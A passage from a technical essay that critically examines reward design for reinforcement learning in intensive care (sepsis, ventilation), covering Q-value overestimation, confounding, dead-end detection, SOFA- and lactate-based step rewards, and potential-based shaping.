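Taking the maximum makes this worse. If all 25 actions in a state have a true value of 60, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10, the highest estimate will average about 80. The update then passes 0.99 × 80, or about 79, back to the previous decision instead of 59.4, and this can happen again one step earlier. More data would shrink the errors for treatments that doctors often gave, but not for those they never gave. Riachi and colleagues cite work showing that algorithms overestimate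 untried actions even when an optimal policy generated all of the training records.

The penalty for a death also spreads backwards less easily than the reward for survival. Suppose a second patient has the same record but dies, so her final reward is −100. The first pass lowers the estimate for her last treatment to −10. However, the update for decision 3 uses the highest estimate in the next state, where the 24 untried actions still have their starting value of 0, so none of the penalty reaches decision 3. This is correct if another treatment would have saved her at the last step. If nothing would have, decision 3 deserves some of the blame, but its estimate cannot fall until the estimates for all the actions available at the last step have fallen. Forbidding rare actions reduces this problem too.

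This may help explain one of Nanayakkara's results. An ordinary algorithm trained with +1 for release from intensive care and −1 for death gave surprisingly high values to dying patients. After Nanayakkara rescaled the values to between 0 and 1, the median for patients who died was still above 0.75 during their last 24 hours. A rescaled value isn't a probability, and 90% of the patients in these records survived, which pulls estimates upwards. Nanayakkara also points out that an algorithm can overestimate every value in a state and still rank the treatments correctly. But a doctor would have good reason to distrust a system that scored patients so favourably within a day of their deaths.

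### When the sickest patients get the most treatment

The recorded outcomes discussed so far were too few and came late, but they were fair evidence about the treatments. Confounding by indication makes the evidence misleading. An invented example has 2,000 patients, half of them severely ill.

| Patients | Treated | Deaths among treated | Untreated | Deaths among untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
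| 1,000 severe | 800 | 320 (40%) | 200 | 100 (50%) |
| 1,000 mild | 100 | 5 (5%) | 900 | 90 (10%) |
| All 2,000 | 900 | 325 (36%) | 1,100 | 190 (17%) |

The treatment lowers mortality by ten percentage points in severely ill patients and by five in mildly ill ones. But overall, treated patients die twice as often as untreated patients, because most treated patients were severely ill to begin with.

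Suppose an algorithm learns from these records with the usual reward of +100 for survival and −100 for death. If the state includes severity, the Q values are 20 with treatment and 0 without it for severe patients, and 90 and 80 for mild patients. The algorithm recommends treating everyone, and 450 of the 2,000 would die. If the state leaves out severity, there is only one state, where treatment has a value of about 28 and no treatment about 65. The algorithm recommends treating nobody, and 600 would die. Under the doctors' actual decisions, 515 died.

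The error came from the state description, which grouped two kinds of patient together, so the algorithm attributed the difference between them to the treatment. The reward and the arithmetic were correct in both cases. With two million patients instead of 2,000, the algorithm would make the same harmful recommendation with more statistical confidence. It would also overestimate how well its policy works, because the estimate of 65 implies that 17% of untreated patients will die, when the true figure for the whole group is 30%.

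Real systems do record severity, but imperfectly. Each of the AI Clinician's states groups broadly similar patients, and doctors may treat one patient in a group more aggressively because of something they saw at the bedside. A version of this problem appeared in a sepsis study by Peng and colleagues (2018), which Riachi and colleagues discuss. For each patient, one part of the system found the 300 most similar recorded states and copied what doctors had done for the patients who survived. The resulting policy tended to recommend no treatment, probably because the survivors among the 300 had been healthier and needed less.

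Riachi and colleagues also describe a simulation by Oberst and Sontag (2019) in which the true effect of every treatment could be checked. The simulated doctors followed a nearly optimal policy, with random actions 5% of the time. Oberst and Sontag trained an algorithm on 1,000 simulated patients without showing it their glucose levels or whether they had diabetes. The learned policy had a high estimated value based on the records, but it did badly when run in the simulator. In one case it stopped treatment for a patient whose visible vital signs were normal but whose glucose was dangerously low.

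Xu and colleagues (2026) warn that a mortality reward can lead to "superstitious learning", because a robust patient may survive poor care and a very sick one may die despite good care. In their tests, a reward based only on outcome gave the lowest return in both sepsis and ventilation. If robust and frail patients are equally likely to get each treatment, differences in frailty average out as records accumulate, and the only difficulty is a shortage of data. But if frail patients get one treatment more often, more records will not remove the bias. Xu and colleagues favour rewards at every step, which supply more feedback, but these can be confounded too, since sicker patients may also improve more slowly.

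### Looking for treatments to avoid

Some researchers have kept the sparse reward but used it to learn which treatments to avoid. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) argue in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* that a fixed set of patient records rarely contains enough evidence to find the best treatment, but may contain enough to identify dangerous ones.

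A **dead-end** is a state from which the patient will die whatever treatment follows. In a **rescue state**, recovery is certain if the right treatments follow, but a bad decision can still move the patient out of that state.

The method uses two value functions, both without discounting. The first, Q_D, comes from a reward of −1 for death and 0 for everything else. The second, Q_R, comes from a reward of +1 for recovery and 0 for everything else. Because there is no discounting, Q_D has a simple meaning:

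−Q_D(s, a) = P_D + F_D + M_D

P_D is the probability that treatment a leads directly to a dead-end, F_D is the probability that the patient dies immediately, and M_D is the probability that the patient avoids both but dies later despite the best possible care. Their sum, −Q_D, is the lowest achievable probability of death after that treatment. If a treatment has a 30% chance of leading to a dead-end and a 10% chance of immediate death, and a patient who avoids both still has a 20% risk of dying later under the best care, then −Q_D = 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52. In a dead-end, Q_D is −1 for every treatment.

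Fatemi and colleagues want a policy to choose a treatment less often the more likely it is to cause a dead-end or immediate death. If that probability is at least λ, the policy should choose the treatment with a probability of no more than 1 − λ. They prove that a policy meets this condition if it obeys

π(s, a) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a)

Because −Q_D includes both P_D and F_D, it is at least λ whenever their sum is, so 1 + Q_D is at most 1 − λ. The treatment in the example has a Q_D of −0.52, so a policy should choose it at most 48% of the time. The limit is zero for a treatment certain to lead to a dead-end.

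The rule works better as a warning than as a complete policy. A policy's treatment probabilities must add up to 1, but in a dead-end the rule limits each of them to zero, so no policy can obey it. The rule is also stricter than necessary for very sick patients. If the best treatment still leaves a 30% risk of death, the policy can choose it at most 70% of the time and must otherwise choose treatments that may be worse.

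In theory, the second value function adds no information. If every stay ends in death or recovery, the highest achievable chance of recovery is 1 minus the lowest achievable chance of death, so Q_R = 1 + Q_D. In practice, separately trained neural networks estimate the two functions, and each network makes its own errors. Requiring both estimates to indicate danger guards against a mistake in one of them.

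### What the dead-end method found in sepsis records

Fatemi and colleagues used data from 19,611 patients with sepsis in MIMIC-III, 1,881 of whom died. They used four-hour steps and the usual 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor. A third network summarised each patient's history as a state. Because few patients died, they added two final steps from patients who had died to every training batch of 62 ordinary steps. They also judged each state by the median value of its 25 treatments instead of the maximum, so that a single overestimate could not make a dying patient look safe.

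A patient got a red flag when the median Q_D was below −0.25 and the median Q_R was below 0.75, and a yellow flag at the looser limits of −0.15 and 0.85. The red-flag limit for Q_D is far from the −1 required for a dead-end. In a small navigation puzzle with known dead-ends, limits of −0.7 and 0.7 separated most of them from other positions. For the patients, the team chose the limits that best separated those who died from those who lived, and they caution against treating a flag as proof that a patient cannot be saved.

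The method was tested on 282 patients who died and 2,660 who survived. Among those who died, 32.6% stayed flagged red for more than eight hours, compared with 0.5% of survivors. At 24 hours before death, the red limits marked more than 12% of treatments as harmful, with a false positive rate of 0.6%.

Earlier warnings were rarer, and less reliable than their low false positive rate suggests. Fatemi and colleagues report that 2.7% of the patients who died had entered a dead-end up to 48 hours beforehand, with a false positive rate of 0.2%. If these rates apply to the whole test set, about 13 patients were flagged, and a doctor who gave up on all of them would have given up on about 5 who survived.

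Fatemi and colleagues also make the more ambitious claim that treatment may have pushed some patients into dead-ends. They aligned the records of 74 patients who died and 77 who survived at each patient's first flag. Before the flag, the two groups had similar SOFA scores and estimated values, and afterwards they diverged. The values began to fall four to eight hours before the flag, and the treatments given had much lower estimated values than the best five of the 25 options. The team concludes that survivors and non-survivors were not inherently different.

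That conclusion goes too far. Lining patients up by their first flag selects people whose estimated values have just crossed the same threshold, which partly explains why those values are similar. Patients with similar SOFA scores may also differ in ways the records missed. In the clinical notes of one patient who died, staff discuss a move to "comfort measures only", which Fatemi and colleagues take as support for the existence of dead-ends. But the decision to withdraw life support may itself make death unavoidable.

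The method is also vulnerable to confounding. Without severity in the data for the 2,000 invented patients, it gives treatment a Q_D of −0.36 and no treatment a Q_D of −0.17. The life-saving treatment would count as dangerous under the red limit, while withholding it would not. Fatemi and colleagues list the causal relation between treatments and outcomes as future work. They had not tested the system at a second hospital or asked clinicians to review its warnings.

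### Using the risk of death at every step

Nanayakkara's method also keeps a single reward, 1 for release from intensive care, but it replaces the fixed discount factor with the estimated chance of surviving the current step. If h(s, a) is the probability of dying during the step, then

Q_S(s, a) = [1 − h(s, a)] × expected maximum of Q_S(s′, a′)

Nanayakkara interprets Q_S as the probability of surviving the stay if the best treatment follows. Q_S is 1 at release and 0 at death. If the risk of dying in the next hour is 2% and the best treatment afterwards gives an expected value of 0.85, Q_S is 0.98 × 0.85, or about 0.83.

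An ordinary Q value has the same interpretation if survival scores 1, death scores 0 and there is no discounting. The new values differ because a separate network estimates h for every recorded hour, so a dangerous state lowers them immediately, without many updates to carry the effect of a death back to earlier states. In the sepsis records, they separated patients who died from survivors much more clearly than ordinary Q values did. However, Nanayakkara trained the network on a sample in which deaths were far more common than in the records, which inflates the estimated risk unless corrected. The values are probably more useful for comparing patients than as literal probabilities. Nanayakkara calls the results preliminary and does not claim that the resulting policy is better than the doctors' own.

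### Predicting death from the next day's prediction

Linking successive states can help with delay even when an algorithm doesn't choose treatments. **Temporal-difference learning**, which includes Q-learning, trains a model to match its own prediction for the patient's next state instead of the final outcome. *Robust Real-Time Mortality Prediction in the Intensive Care Unit* (Frost, Li and Harris, 2024) used a simpler form that predicts death under the care doctors gave. This form averages over what happened next instead of taking a maximum, so it avoids the overestimates that come from selecting the highest value.

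An example with two patients shows the advantage of temporal-difference learning. They start in different states and pass through a similar state the next day. The first later dies and the second survives. A model trained on final outcomes may predict a 100% risk for the first patient's starting state and 0% for the second's. A temporal-difference model gives the shared state a risk of 50% and passes that figure back to both starting states. This reduces the influence of chance events late in a stay, but it can introduce bias, because the average is misleading if the two patients were not alike.

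Frost and colleagues trained their models on about 65,000 patients from MIMIC-IV and tested them on about 21,000 from a hospital in Salzburg. The reward was 1 for death and 0 for survival, with no discounting. The next state was usually about a day after the current one. For comparison, they trained supervised models directly on whether patients died within 1, 3, 7, 14 or 28 days.

The measure of accuracy was the AUROC, the probability that a model assigns a higher predicted risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table shows the best result from any directly trained model in each test.

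| Death within | Boston: temporal-difference | Boston: best direct model | Salzburg: temporal-difference | Salzburg: best direct model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.874 | 0.901 | 0.865 | 0.871 |
| 7 days | 0.832 | 0.821 | 0.797 | 0.741 |
| 28 days | 0.839 | 0.801 | 0.788 | 0.692 |

Direct training predicted one-day deaths better, when there is little delay. The temporal-difference model predicted 28-day deaths better, especially in the hospital whose data were not used in training. The directly trained models provide only weak evidence that delay itself is a problem. In Boston, the model trained on three-day deaths predicted 28-day deaths better than the model trained on 28-day deaths (0.801 against 0.796), and in Salzburg the model trained on one-day deaths did (0.692 against 0.688). These gaps are small, and neither short-term model beat the 28-day model in both hospitals.

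These results are about prediction, and accurate predictions can be a poor guide to treatment. Riachi and colleagues cite patients with both asthma and pneumonia, who appeared to have a lower risk of death than other pneumonia patients because they were more likely to get intensive care. A model could predict their survival correctly, but a hospital that used it to decide who needed intensive care would wrongly send these patients elsewhere.

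### Training on simulated patients

If records are scarce, a designer can train a model of how patients respond to treatment, then train the policy on simulated patients. *medDreamer* (Xu, Perera and colleagues, 2025) does this for sepsis and mechanical ventilation. It only partly tests a sparse reward, because it combines a final reward for survival with step rewards, which for sepsis come from changes in SOFA and lactate.

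The patient model turns irregular measurements into a compact description of the patient's state. Its inputs include which measurements are missing and how long ago staff last took each one, because doctors tend to order tests when they are worried. The model uses the current state and treatment to predict the next state, and uses each state to predict the reward and whether the stay continues. In the first phase of training, the policy learns from 50 steps of recorded care followed by 10 simulated ones. In the second, it learns entirely from simulated sequences of 15 steps.

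For sepsis, Xu and colleagues estimated from 21,233 MIMIC-IV patients that 90-day mortality would fall from 23.44% under the doctors' treatment decisions to 14.25% under the policy. For ventilation, they estimated from 21,595 patients in a database of many American hospitals that hospital mortality would fall from 18.27% to 12.44%. The sepsis results are inconsistent. They report a decrease of 11.19%, but the difference between their figures is 9.19 percentage points, and the estimate of 14.25% lies outside their confidence interval of 14.6% to 17.5%.

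Xu and colleagues estimated these figures rather than counting deaths under the policy. They plotted how often patients had died at each level of expected return, then read off the mortality at the policy's average expected return. This assumes that a policy which raises the expected return will lower deaths by as much as the difference seen between patients. But some patients had high returns because they were less ill to begin with.

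Their experiments with parts of the system suggest that most of its performance came from simulation. A policy trained only in the second phase, on simulated sequences alone, scored 0.27 and 0.19 on two off-policy measures, the same as the complete system. A policy trained only in the first phase scored 0.19 and 0.14. But extending the simulated part of the first phase from 10 steps to 30 lowered the complete system's scores to 0.22 and 0.16.

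Simulated patients can help with credit assignment by letting an algorithm follow the consequences of many treatment sequences, but they add no new deaths or recoveries to the evidence. They also reproduce the confounding in the records. A patient model trained on the 2,000 invented patients without data on their severity would simulate deaths in 36% of treated patients and 17% of untreated ones. A policy trained on a million of these simulated patients would still learn to withhold the treatment.

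## Organ-failure scores and laboratory values as step rewards

Designers can also give the algorithm more feedback by using measurements in intensive-care records that change every few hours. A **step reward** turns these measurements into a number at every time step, usually based on how much a score or laboratory value has changed. If lactate falls soon after a dose, the dose gets credit at once. But the designer has to decide how much weight to give each change relative to the other measurements and to a death.

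### The SOFA and lactate reward, term by term

Later papers often adapt the reward that Raghu and colleagues published in 2017, and some print it differently. In the original, the reward for moving from one reading to the next is

r = −0.025 × [SOFA unchanged and above 0] − 0.125 × (change in SOFA) − 2 × tanh(change in lactate)

The bracket equals 1 if the condition is true and 0 if not. Each change is the later value minus the earlier one, so a rise in SOFA or lactate lowers the reward. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, roughly equals its input for small changes and levels off at 1 or −1 for large ones, so lactate can add or subtract at most 2 per step. The end of the stay brings a reward of +15 for survival or −15 for death.

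The invented patient's four intervals give these rewards:

| Interval | Change in SOFA | SOFA terms | Change in lactate | Lactate term | Step reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | −0.125 | +1 | −1.523 | −1.648 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.025 | −1 | +1.523 | +1.498 |
| 3 | −2 | +0.250 | −1 | +1.523 | +1.773 |
| 4 | −1 | +0.125 | −1 | +1.523 | +1.648 |
| Total | −2 | +0.225 | −2 | +3.046 | +3.271 |

Lactate accounts for 93% of the total. A fall of 1 mmol/L in one step adds as much reward as a fall of 12 SOFA points, and a recovery from the worst possible SOFA score to a perfect one would add only 3 to the reward. In practice, this is a lactate reward with a small adjustment for organ failure. The reward for the second interval, when lactate fell and SOFA did not, is almost as large as the reward for the fourth, when both improved.

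The tanh function also makes the reward depend on how quickly lactate changes. A fall from 6 to 2 earns 2.00 in one step but a total of 6.09 over four equal steps. Whether such differences change the best policy depends on the mathematical form of the step reward.

Raghu and colleagues write that a good reward should penalise high SOFA scores, but the first term of their reward subtracts the same 0.025 whether the score stays at 2 or at 20. Four of the six parts of SOFA depend on blood samples, which staff don't necessarily take every four hours. If a designer fills the gaps with the last known value, as Zhang and colleagues do in their brain-injury data, SOFA may stay the same because nobody has taken a new sample, and the term can then penalise missing data.

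Raghu and colleagues tried several sets of weights and chose values that would keep the step rewards from outweighing the final one. No single step reward does, but over a whole stay they can add up to nearly as much. A patient whose lactate falls from 10 to 1 in nine equal steps earns 13.7 points from lactate alone, compared with 15 for surviving. The final reward of ±15 also helped keep the neural network stable during training. The team limited the network's target values to between −20 and +20, which would cut off part of this patient's return of 28.7.

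### How many SOFA points is a death worth?

Adding a SOFA term to a survival reward determines how many SOFA points count as much as one death. In Raghu and colleagues' reward, survival and death differ by 30 points and one SOFA point is worth 0.125, so dying instead of surviving lowers the reward as much as a rise of 30 / 0.125 = 240 SOFA points. No patient's score can rise by more than 24, but the algorithm averages over many patients, so small improvements in many of them can offset a few deaths.

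*Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), whose policy chooses exact doses instead of dose levels, uses a different rate, with a final reward of ±25 and a penalty of 1 for each point SOFA rises. It also subtracts 0.1 times the current SOFA score at every two-hour step, in place of the small penalty for an unchanged score. The lactate term has the same weight as in the original, but the printed formula subtracts a lactate reading from itself, which would always give zero and is presumably a misprint.

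The table compares the three rewards without discounting. The last two columns show how many extra deaths per 1,000 patients an average improvement of one unit would offset.

| Reward | Survival minus death | One SOFA point | SOFA points per death | Deaths offset by 1 SOFA point | Deaths offset by a 1 mmol/L fall in lactate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raghu and colleagues | 30 | 0.125 | 240 | 4 | 51 |
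| Wang and colleagues | 50 | 1 | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 100 | 0.3 | 333 | 3 | not scored |

The figure of 50 for Wang and colleagues leaves out the penalty on the current score. If SOFA rises by a point at the start of their 24-hour record and stays there, the total penalty is about 2 points, so the rate falls to about 25. Discounting also lowers the rates, because it shrinks the final reward much more than the reward for an early change in SOFA. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a final reward 17 steps away, the rate of 240 falls to about 202.

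None of the three papers justifies its rate. Raghu and colleagues explain only the general size of their step rewards, and Wang and colleagues say they tried several values but not how they chose between them. Zhang and colleagues defend the use of SOFA, but not the weight of 0.3. They say SOFA is strongly associated with mortality, and cite a study of trauma patients in which the score at admission distinguished survivors from patients who died, while lactate did not. If the same were true in sepsis, it would be a reason for Raghu and colleagues' reward to give SOFA more weight than lactate, rather than less, but findings in trauma patients may not apply to sepsis.

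A defensible rate would depend on why SOFA is in the reward. If SOFA matters only because it predicts death, the final reward already covers it, and a separate term counts the same harm twice. If organ failure also matters because survivors may be left with damaged kidneys or lungs, the rate expresses a value judgement, which patients and doctors could help make. If the SOFA term is there only to speed up learning, its weight need not reflect anyone's values, provided that the term leaves the best policy unchanged.

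The relative weights of the reward terms can also help check published results. Wang and colleagues estimate an average value of 52.47 for their policy and 13.19 for the doctors' treatment, which they translate into survival rates of 84.4% and 81.3%. On their scale, an increase of 3.1 percentage points in survival is worth about 1.6 points. The other 38 points would have to come from SOFA and lactate or from estimation error. Error seems more likely, because a patient whose SOFA falls from 8 to 0 and whose lactate falls from 4 to 1 earns at most 14 points from these changes and 25 for surviving, well short of the reported average.

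Zhang and colleagues' results are inconsistent in the opposite direction. They estimate that survival would rise from 81.1% to 88.0%, which should add at least 4.9 points to the return even after discounting over 72 hours, but their reported return rises by only 1.9 points. SOFA scores would have to end about ten points worse under their policy to account for the difference.

### When the score counts the treatment

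SOFA depends partly on the treatment the algorithm is supposed to choose. In the original version, a patient on any dose of norepinephrine gets at least 3 points for circulation, and a patient on more than 0.1 µg/kg/min gets 4.

Suppose a patient has a mean arterial pressure of 60 mmHg without drugs, which gives her a circulation score of 1. A doctor starts norepinephrine at 0.15 µg/kg/min and her pressure rises to 75, as intended, but her score rises to 4. The immediate penalty is 0.375 under Raghu and colleagues' reward, 0.9 under Zhang and colleagues', and 3 under Wang and colleagues', which is equivalent to a fall of six percentage points in the chance of survival.

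This scoring makes sense as a measure of illness, because a patient who needs norepinephrine to maintain a normal blood pressure is sicker than one who doesn't. But a reward based on the change in score treats that change as the result of the latest action, so the three points added for norepinephrine become a penalty for giving it.

Raghu and colleagues' reward gives lactate a large weight, so if better blood flow lowers lactate by just 0.19 mmol/L in the same step, that cancels the penalty. Zhang and colleagues' reward has no lactate term. Their policy chooses a blood pressure range instead of a drug dose, so it can lose points for choosing a healthy pressure if the patient needs norepinephrine to reach it.

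Part of the penalty is temporary. If the patient recovers and staff stop the drug, her SOFA score falls and the reward rises by a similar amount. But Wang and colleagues' penalty on the current score continues for as long as the drug runs, and their records cover only 24 hours, so a patient still on norepinephrine at the end never receives the offsetting reward. SOFA is also usually calculated from the worst values in 24 hours. With four-hour steps, the improvement after stopping the drug might therefore not appear until six steps later, when the algorithm would credit it to a different decision.

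A designer may reasonably penalize vasopressor use, since the drugs can harm patients, but SOFA distributes the penalty oddly. On the AI Clinician's dose levels, starting even the smallest dose adds at least two points, while an increase from the fourth level to the fifth adds none. The score therefore discourages starting the drug but not raising a dose that is already high. An explicit penalty per unit of the drug would be easier to defend.

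The 2025 revision, SOFA-2, reduces but does not eliminate this problem. A low dose of a vasopressor now scores 2, a medium dose 3 and higher doses more, according to *Reviewing SOFA-2*, an ACDIS guide for staff who document hospital care. *SOFA-2 Update*, a medical newsletter, puts the limit for a low dose at 0.2 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine and epinephrine combined. The patient in the example would therefore go from 1 to 2 instead of from 1 to 4. An infusion counts only if it lasts at least an hour (*Prognostic discrimination of SOFA-2 vs. SOFA-1 and incremental information from cardiovascular scoring*).

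SOFA-2 also counts drugs that the original score ignored. Under the original, a policy could lower SOFA by replacing norepinephrine with vasopressin, another vasopressor, even if the patient didn't improve. SOFA-2 prevents this, but it adds a point when a doctor gives vasopressin together with low-dose norepinephrine. The lung score also still depends on treatment, because patients can score 3 or 4 only if they are receiving breathing support, which now includes high-flow nasal oxygen.

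The SOFA-2 revision provides no evidence that changes in SOFA over a few hours are a reliable reward. Ranzani and colleagues tested how well the first-day score predicts death in intensive care and found an AUROC of 0.79 for SOFA-2 and 0.77 for the original. They also tested daily scores over the first week. They did not test changes over two or four hours, which the step rewards use.

### Predicted risk of death as a reward

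A designer can avoid choosing a weight for each measurement by training a model to combine them into a predicted risk of death. Peng, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Sepsis Treatment Strategies by Combining Deep and Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning*, did this with a small neural network. If f is the predicted risk at one reading and f′ the risk at the next, the reward is

r = ln[f / (1 − f)] − ln[f′ / (1 − f′)]

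The ratio f / (1 − f) is the odds of death, and its logarithm is the log-odds. The printed formula contains an extra factor of f′, but the accompanying description shows that the reward is the fall in log-odds. If the invented patient's predicted risk falls from 20% to 10% over her stay, the step rewards add up to 0.81 without discounting, however her risk varied in between. Across about 186,000 recorded steps, the rewards lay between −3 and 3.

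Peng and colleagues used log-odds because the predicted probabilities varied over a fairly small range. But this choice gives a lot of weight to patients who are already at low risk. A fall in the risk of death from 2% to 1% earns a reward of 0.70, about the same as a fall from 50% to 33%, although the second prevents 17 times as many deaths if the predictions are right.

Rewarding reductions in the log-odds of death can rank two policies in the wrong order. Suppose every patient under policy A ends with a 10% predicted risk of death, while under policy B half end at 1% and half at 30%. The average log-odds are −2.20 under A and −2.72 under B, so B earns the higher reward, even though the predictions imply 100 deaths per 1,000 patients under A and 155 under B. Rewarding the change in probability instead would avoid this reversal.

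The reward also has no term for actual death, so a patient who dies after a last predicted risk of 5% counts as a success. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their objective was low predicted risk, not survival, and explain that they could not reliably evaluate policies on mortality. The predictor classified 73.1% of test cases correctly, so predicted and actual outcomes differed in more than a quarter of them. Their patient variables include SOFA and vasopressor dose, and if the predictor used either, starting a vasopressor could itself raise the predicted risk.

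Parbhoo, Gottesman and colleagues (2018), in *Improving counterfactual reasoning with kernelised dynamic mixing models*, used the log-odds themselves as a cost at each step, on the advice of clinicians, so the total cost depends on how long a patient spends at each level of risk. Log-odds are negative below a risk of 50%, so each extra step at low risk reduces the total. Above 50%, each extra step increases it, so an early death could have a lower total cost than a slow recovery unless the designer adds a separate penalty for dying. Parbhoo and colleagues planned only five four-hour steps ahead, which limits the effect but does not correct the incentive.

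### Early-warning scores and blood pressure targets

Vital signs offer a more frequent signal than blood tests. The National Early Warning Score 2 (NEWS2), which British hospitals use to detect deteriorating patients, combines breathing rate, oxygen saturation, use of supplemental oxygen, systolic blood pressure, pulse, consciousness and temperature. The total runs from 0 to 20, and a higher score is worse. A simple step reward is the earlier score minus the later one, so a fall from 9 to 6 gives a reward of 3.

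NEWS2 does not count vasopressors. If norepinephrine raises a patient's systolic pressure from 88 to 105 mmHg, her NEWS2 score falls by 2, while the same infusion can raise her SOFA score by 3. The sign of the reward for an effective dose therefore depends on which score the designer chose. NEWS2 does count supplemental oxygen, adding 2 points for it. If oxygen raises a patient's saturation from 90% to 95%, her score falls by 2 for the better saturation and rises by 2 for the oxygen, so the reward is zero.

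A designer can also reward blood pressure directly. One possible formula subtracts a point for every mmHg outside a target range of 65 to 75:

r = −max(0, 65 − MAP) − max(0, MAP − 75)

A mean arterial pressure (MAP) of 60 scores −5, 70 scores 0 and 85 scores −10. Work on sedation uses related rewards. *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing* describes a system by Padmanabhan and colleagues that controlled the sedative propofol while keeping blood pressure within a desired range.

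A target blood pressure range is a sensible safety limit for a sedative, which can lower blood pressure as a side effect. It is a weaker measure of success for vasopressors, because they raise blood pressure directly. An algorithm can earn the full reward by adjusting the dose until the pressure is in range, even if blood flow to the organs does not improve. In some trials, improvements in markers like blood pressure have been accompanied by worse survival.

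### Oxygen, dead space and the choice of weights

Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024) faced the same problem with ventilators in *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, and tested how much the weights mattered. They used data from 1,118 admissions of COVID-19 patients to Dutch intensive-care units. Each hour, the policy chose the fraction of oxygen in the air the patient breathed (FiO₂) and the positive end-expiratory pressure (PEEP), which keeps the lungs partly inflated between breaths.

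Their step reward used two measurements. The P/F ratio is the pressure of oxygen in arterial blood divided by FiO₂, and higher is better. Dead space is the share of each breath that reaches parts of the lung where no gas exchange takes place, estimated as

dead space = (arterial CO₂ − exhaled CO₂) / arterial CO₂

If the arterial pressure of carbon dioxide is 50 mmHg and the exhaled pressure is 35, the dead space is 30%.

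Like SOFA, the P/F ratio depends partly on the treatment. If a doctor lowers FiO₂ from 0.6 to 0.5, for example, the ratio can rise from 150 to 160 even though the patient's blood oxygen falls from 90 to 80 mmHg. The lower FiO₂ may still be better for the patient's lungs, but the ratio does not distinguish that benefit from an improvement in the lungs themselves.

The appendix, *Reward Function Formulation for Reinforcement Learning Model*, gives the exact rules. A P/F ratio above 300 earns 3 points at each step. Below 300, the printed rules subtract a point if the ratio rises by more than 20% and add one if it falls by more than 20%, even though a rise is an improvement. The signs for dead space also look reversed. These may be misprints, or the team may have measured changes backwards in time; otherwise, the code penalised improvement.

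The final reward includes 150 points for patients who go home and 50 for those who came from home but leave for a nursing home or other facility. It also includes up to 150 points for survivors who leave intensive care quickly. Roggeveen and colleagues used length of stay as a substitute for quality of life because they had too little data from after discharge.

The penalty for death in intensive care depends on when it happens: 300 within 72 hours, 200 from day 3 to day 7, 100 from day 7 to day 28, and 200 after that. Delaying a death from day 6 to day 8 therefore reduces the penalty by 100, while delaying one from day 27 to day 29 increases it by 100. The appendix does not explain why the penalty is higher after day 28.

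Roggeveen and colleagues treat the best balance between the step and final rewards as unknown, so they trained models with the step rewards weighted by 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 4 or 8. The final rewards for the best and worst outcomes differ by about 600 points. Without discounting, a patient with a P/F ratio above 300 would need 800 hours to earn that many points at the lowest weight, but only 25 hours at the highest. At the highest weight, one extra day with good oxygen levels earns more points than going home.

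The team trained 69,120 models and derived two policies from each. One always chose the action with the highest estimated value, and the other could change PEEP or FiO₂ by only one level at a time while the patient was on a ventilator. Of these 138,240 policies, 17,182 performed well in a first evaluation on past records. The team then re-evaluated those with the other five weights, which changed the balance between step and final rewards. Only 9,635 still performed well, a drop of 44%.

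This is direct evidence that arbitrary weights can determine whether a policy looks better than the doctors' treatment. Other designers could run the same test, but they rarely report results for more than one set of weights. Roggeveen and colleagues suggest that patients' preferences, such as whether they value survival or quality of life more, could help set the weights.

Passing the test is weak evidence that a policy is safe. One model whose policies passed gave unusually low values to one combination of high PEEP and high FiO₂, and the team thought this bias could rule the model out for clinical use. All six versions of the reward used the same measurements and rules, so changing the weight might not reveal a rule with the wrong sign or a P/F ratio that improved without benefiting the patient.

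## Adding step rewards without changing the goal

Step rewards of a certain mathematical form leave the best policy unchanged, however large they are, so the designer doesn't have to balance them against the final reward.

*Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) recounts that early attempts to guide learning with extra rewards changed the best policy in unpredictable ways. The standard example is a program that Randløv and Alstrøm trained in 1998 to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

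Klassen's (2016) university slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate the problem with a row of positions. Each move loses 1 point, and reaching the goal earns 100. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each move towards the goal, a move forwards gains 2 points and a move back still loses 1. The program can then gain points without limit by moving back and forth, 1 point per round trip, and never reaching the goal. If the designer also subtracts 3 for each move back, a round trip loses 2 points, as it did originally, and reaching the goal is best again.

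### The theorem and its proof

A **potential**, Φ (phi), is a function that assigns a number to every state. **Potential-based shaping** keeps the original reward and adds to it, at every step,

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that this addition does not change which policies are best.

The proof takes only a few lines if every stay comes to an end. Suppose a patient passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and the stay ends in state s_T. The discounted sum of the added rewards is

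[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels the −γ²Φ(s₂) in the third, and so on to the end of the stay, leaving only γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the designer sets the potential to zero at the end, the sum is −Φ(s₀). Treatment cannot change the patient's starting state, so shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount.

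The argument works from any state, so the new action values are

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

Shaping subtracts the same number from the value of every treatment available in a state, so the treatments keep the same order. Klassen notes that this subtraction applies to the values of any policy, not just the best one. A policy that falls 3 points short of the best therefore still falls 3 points short after shaping.

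For example, let Φ be the negative of the SOFA score, with no discounting and a final reward of +100 or −100. The table compares the invented patient with another who starts with the same score and dies. Each stay ends with the fourth interval, so the potential after it is zero regardless of the last SOFA score.

| SOFA before each decision | Added rewards | Total added | Final reward | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
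| 8, 9, 9, 7, then survives | −1, 0, +2, +7 | +8 | +100 | 108 |
| 8, 11, 14, 17, then dies | −3, −3, −3, +17 | +8 | −100 | −92 |

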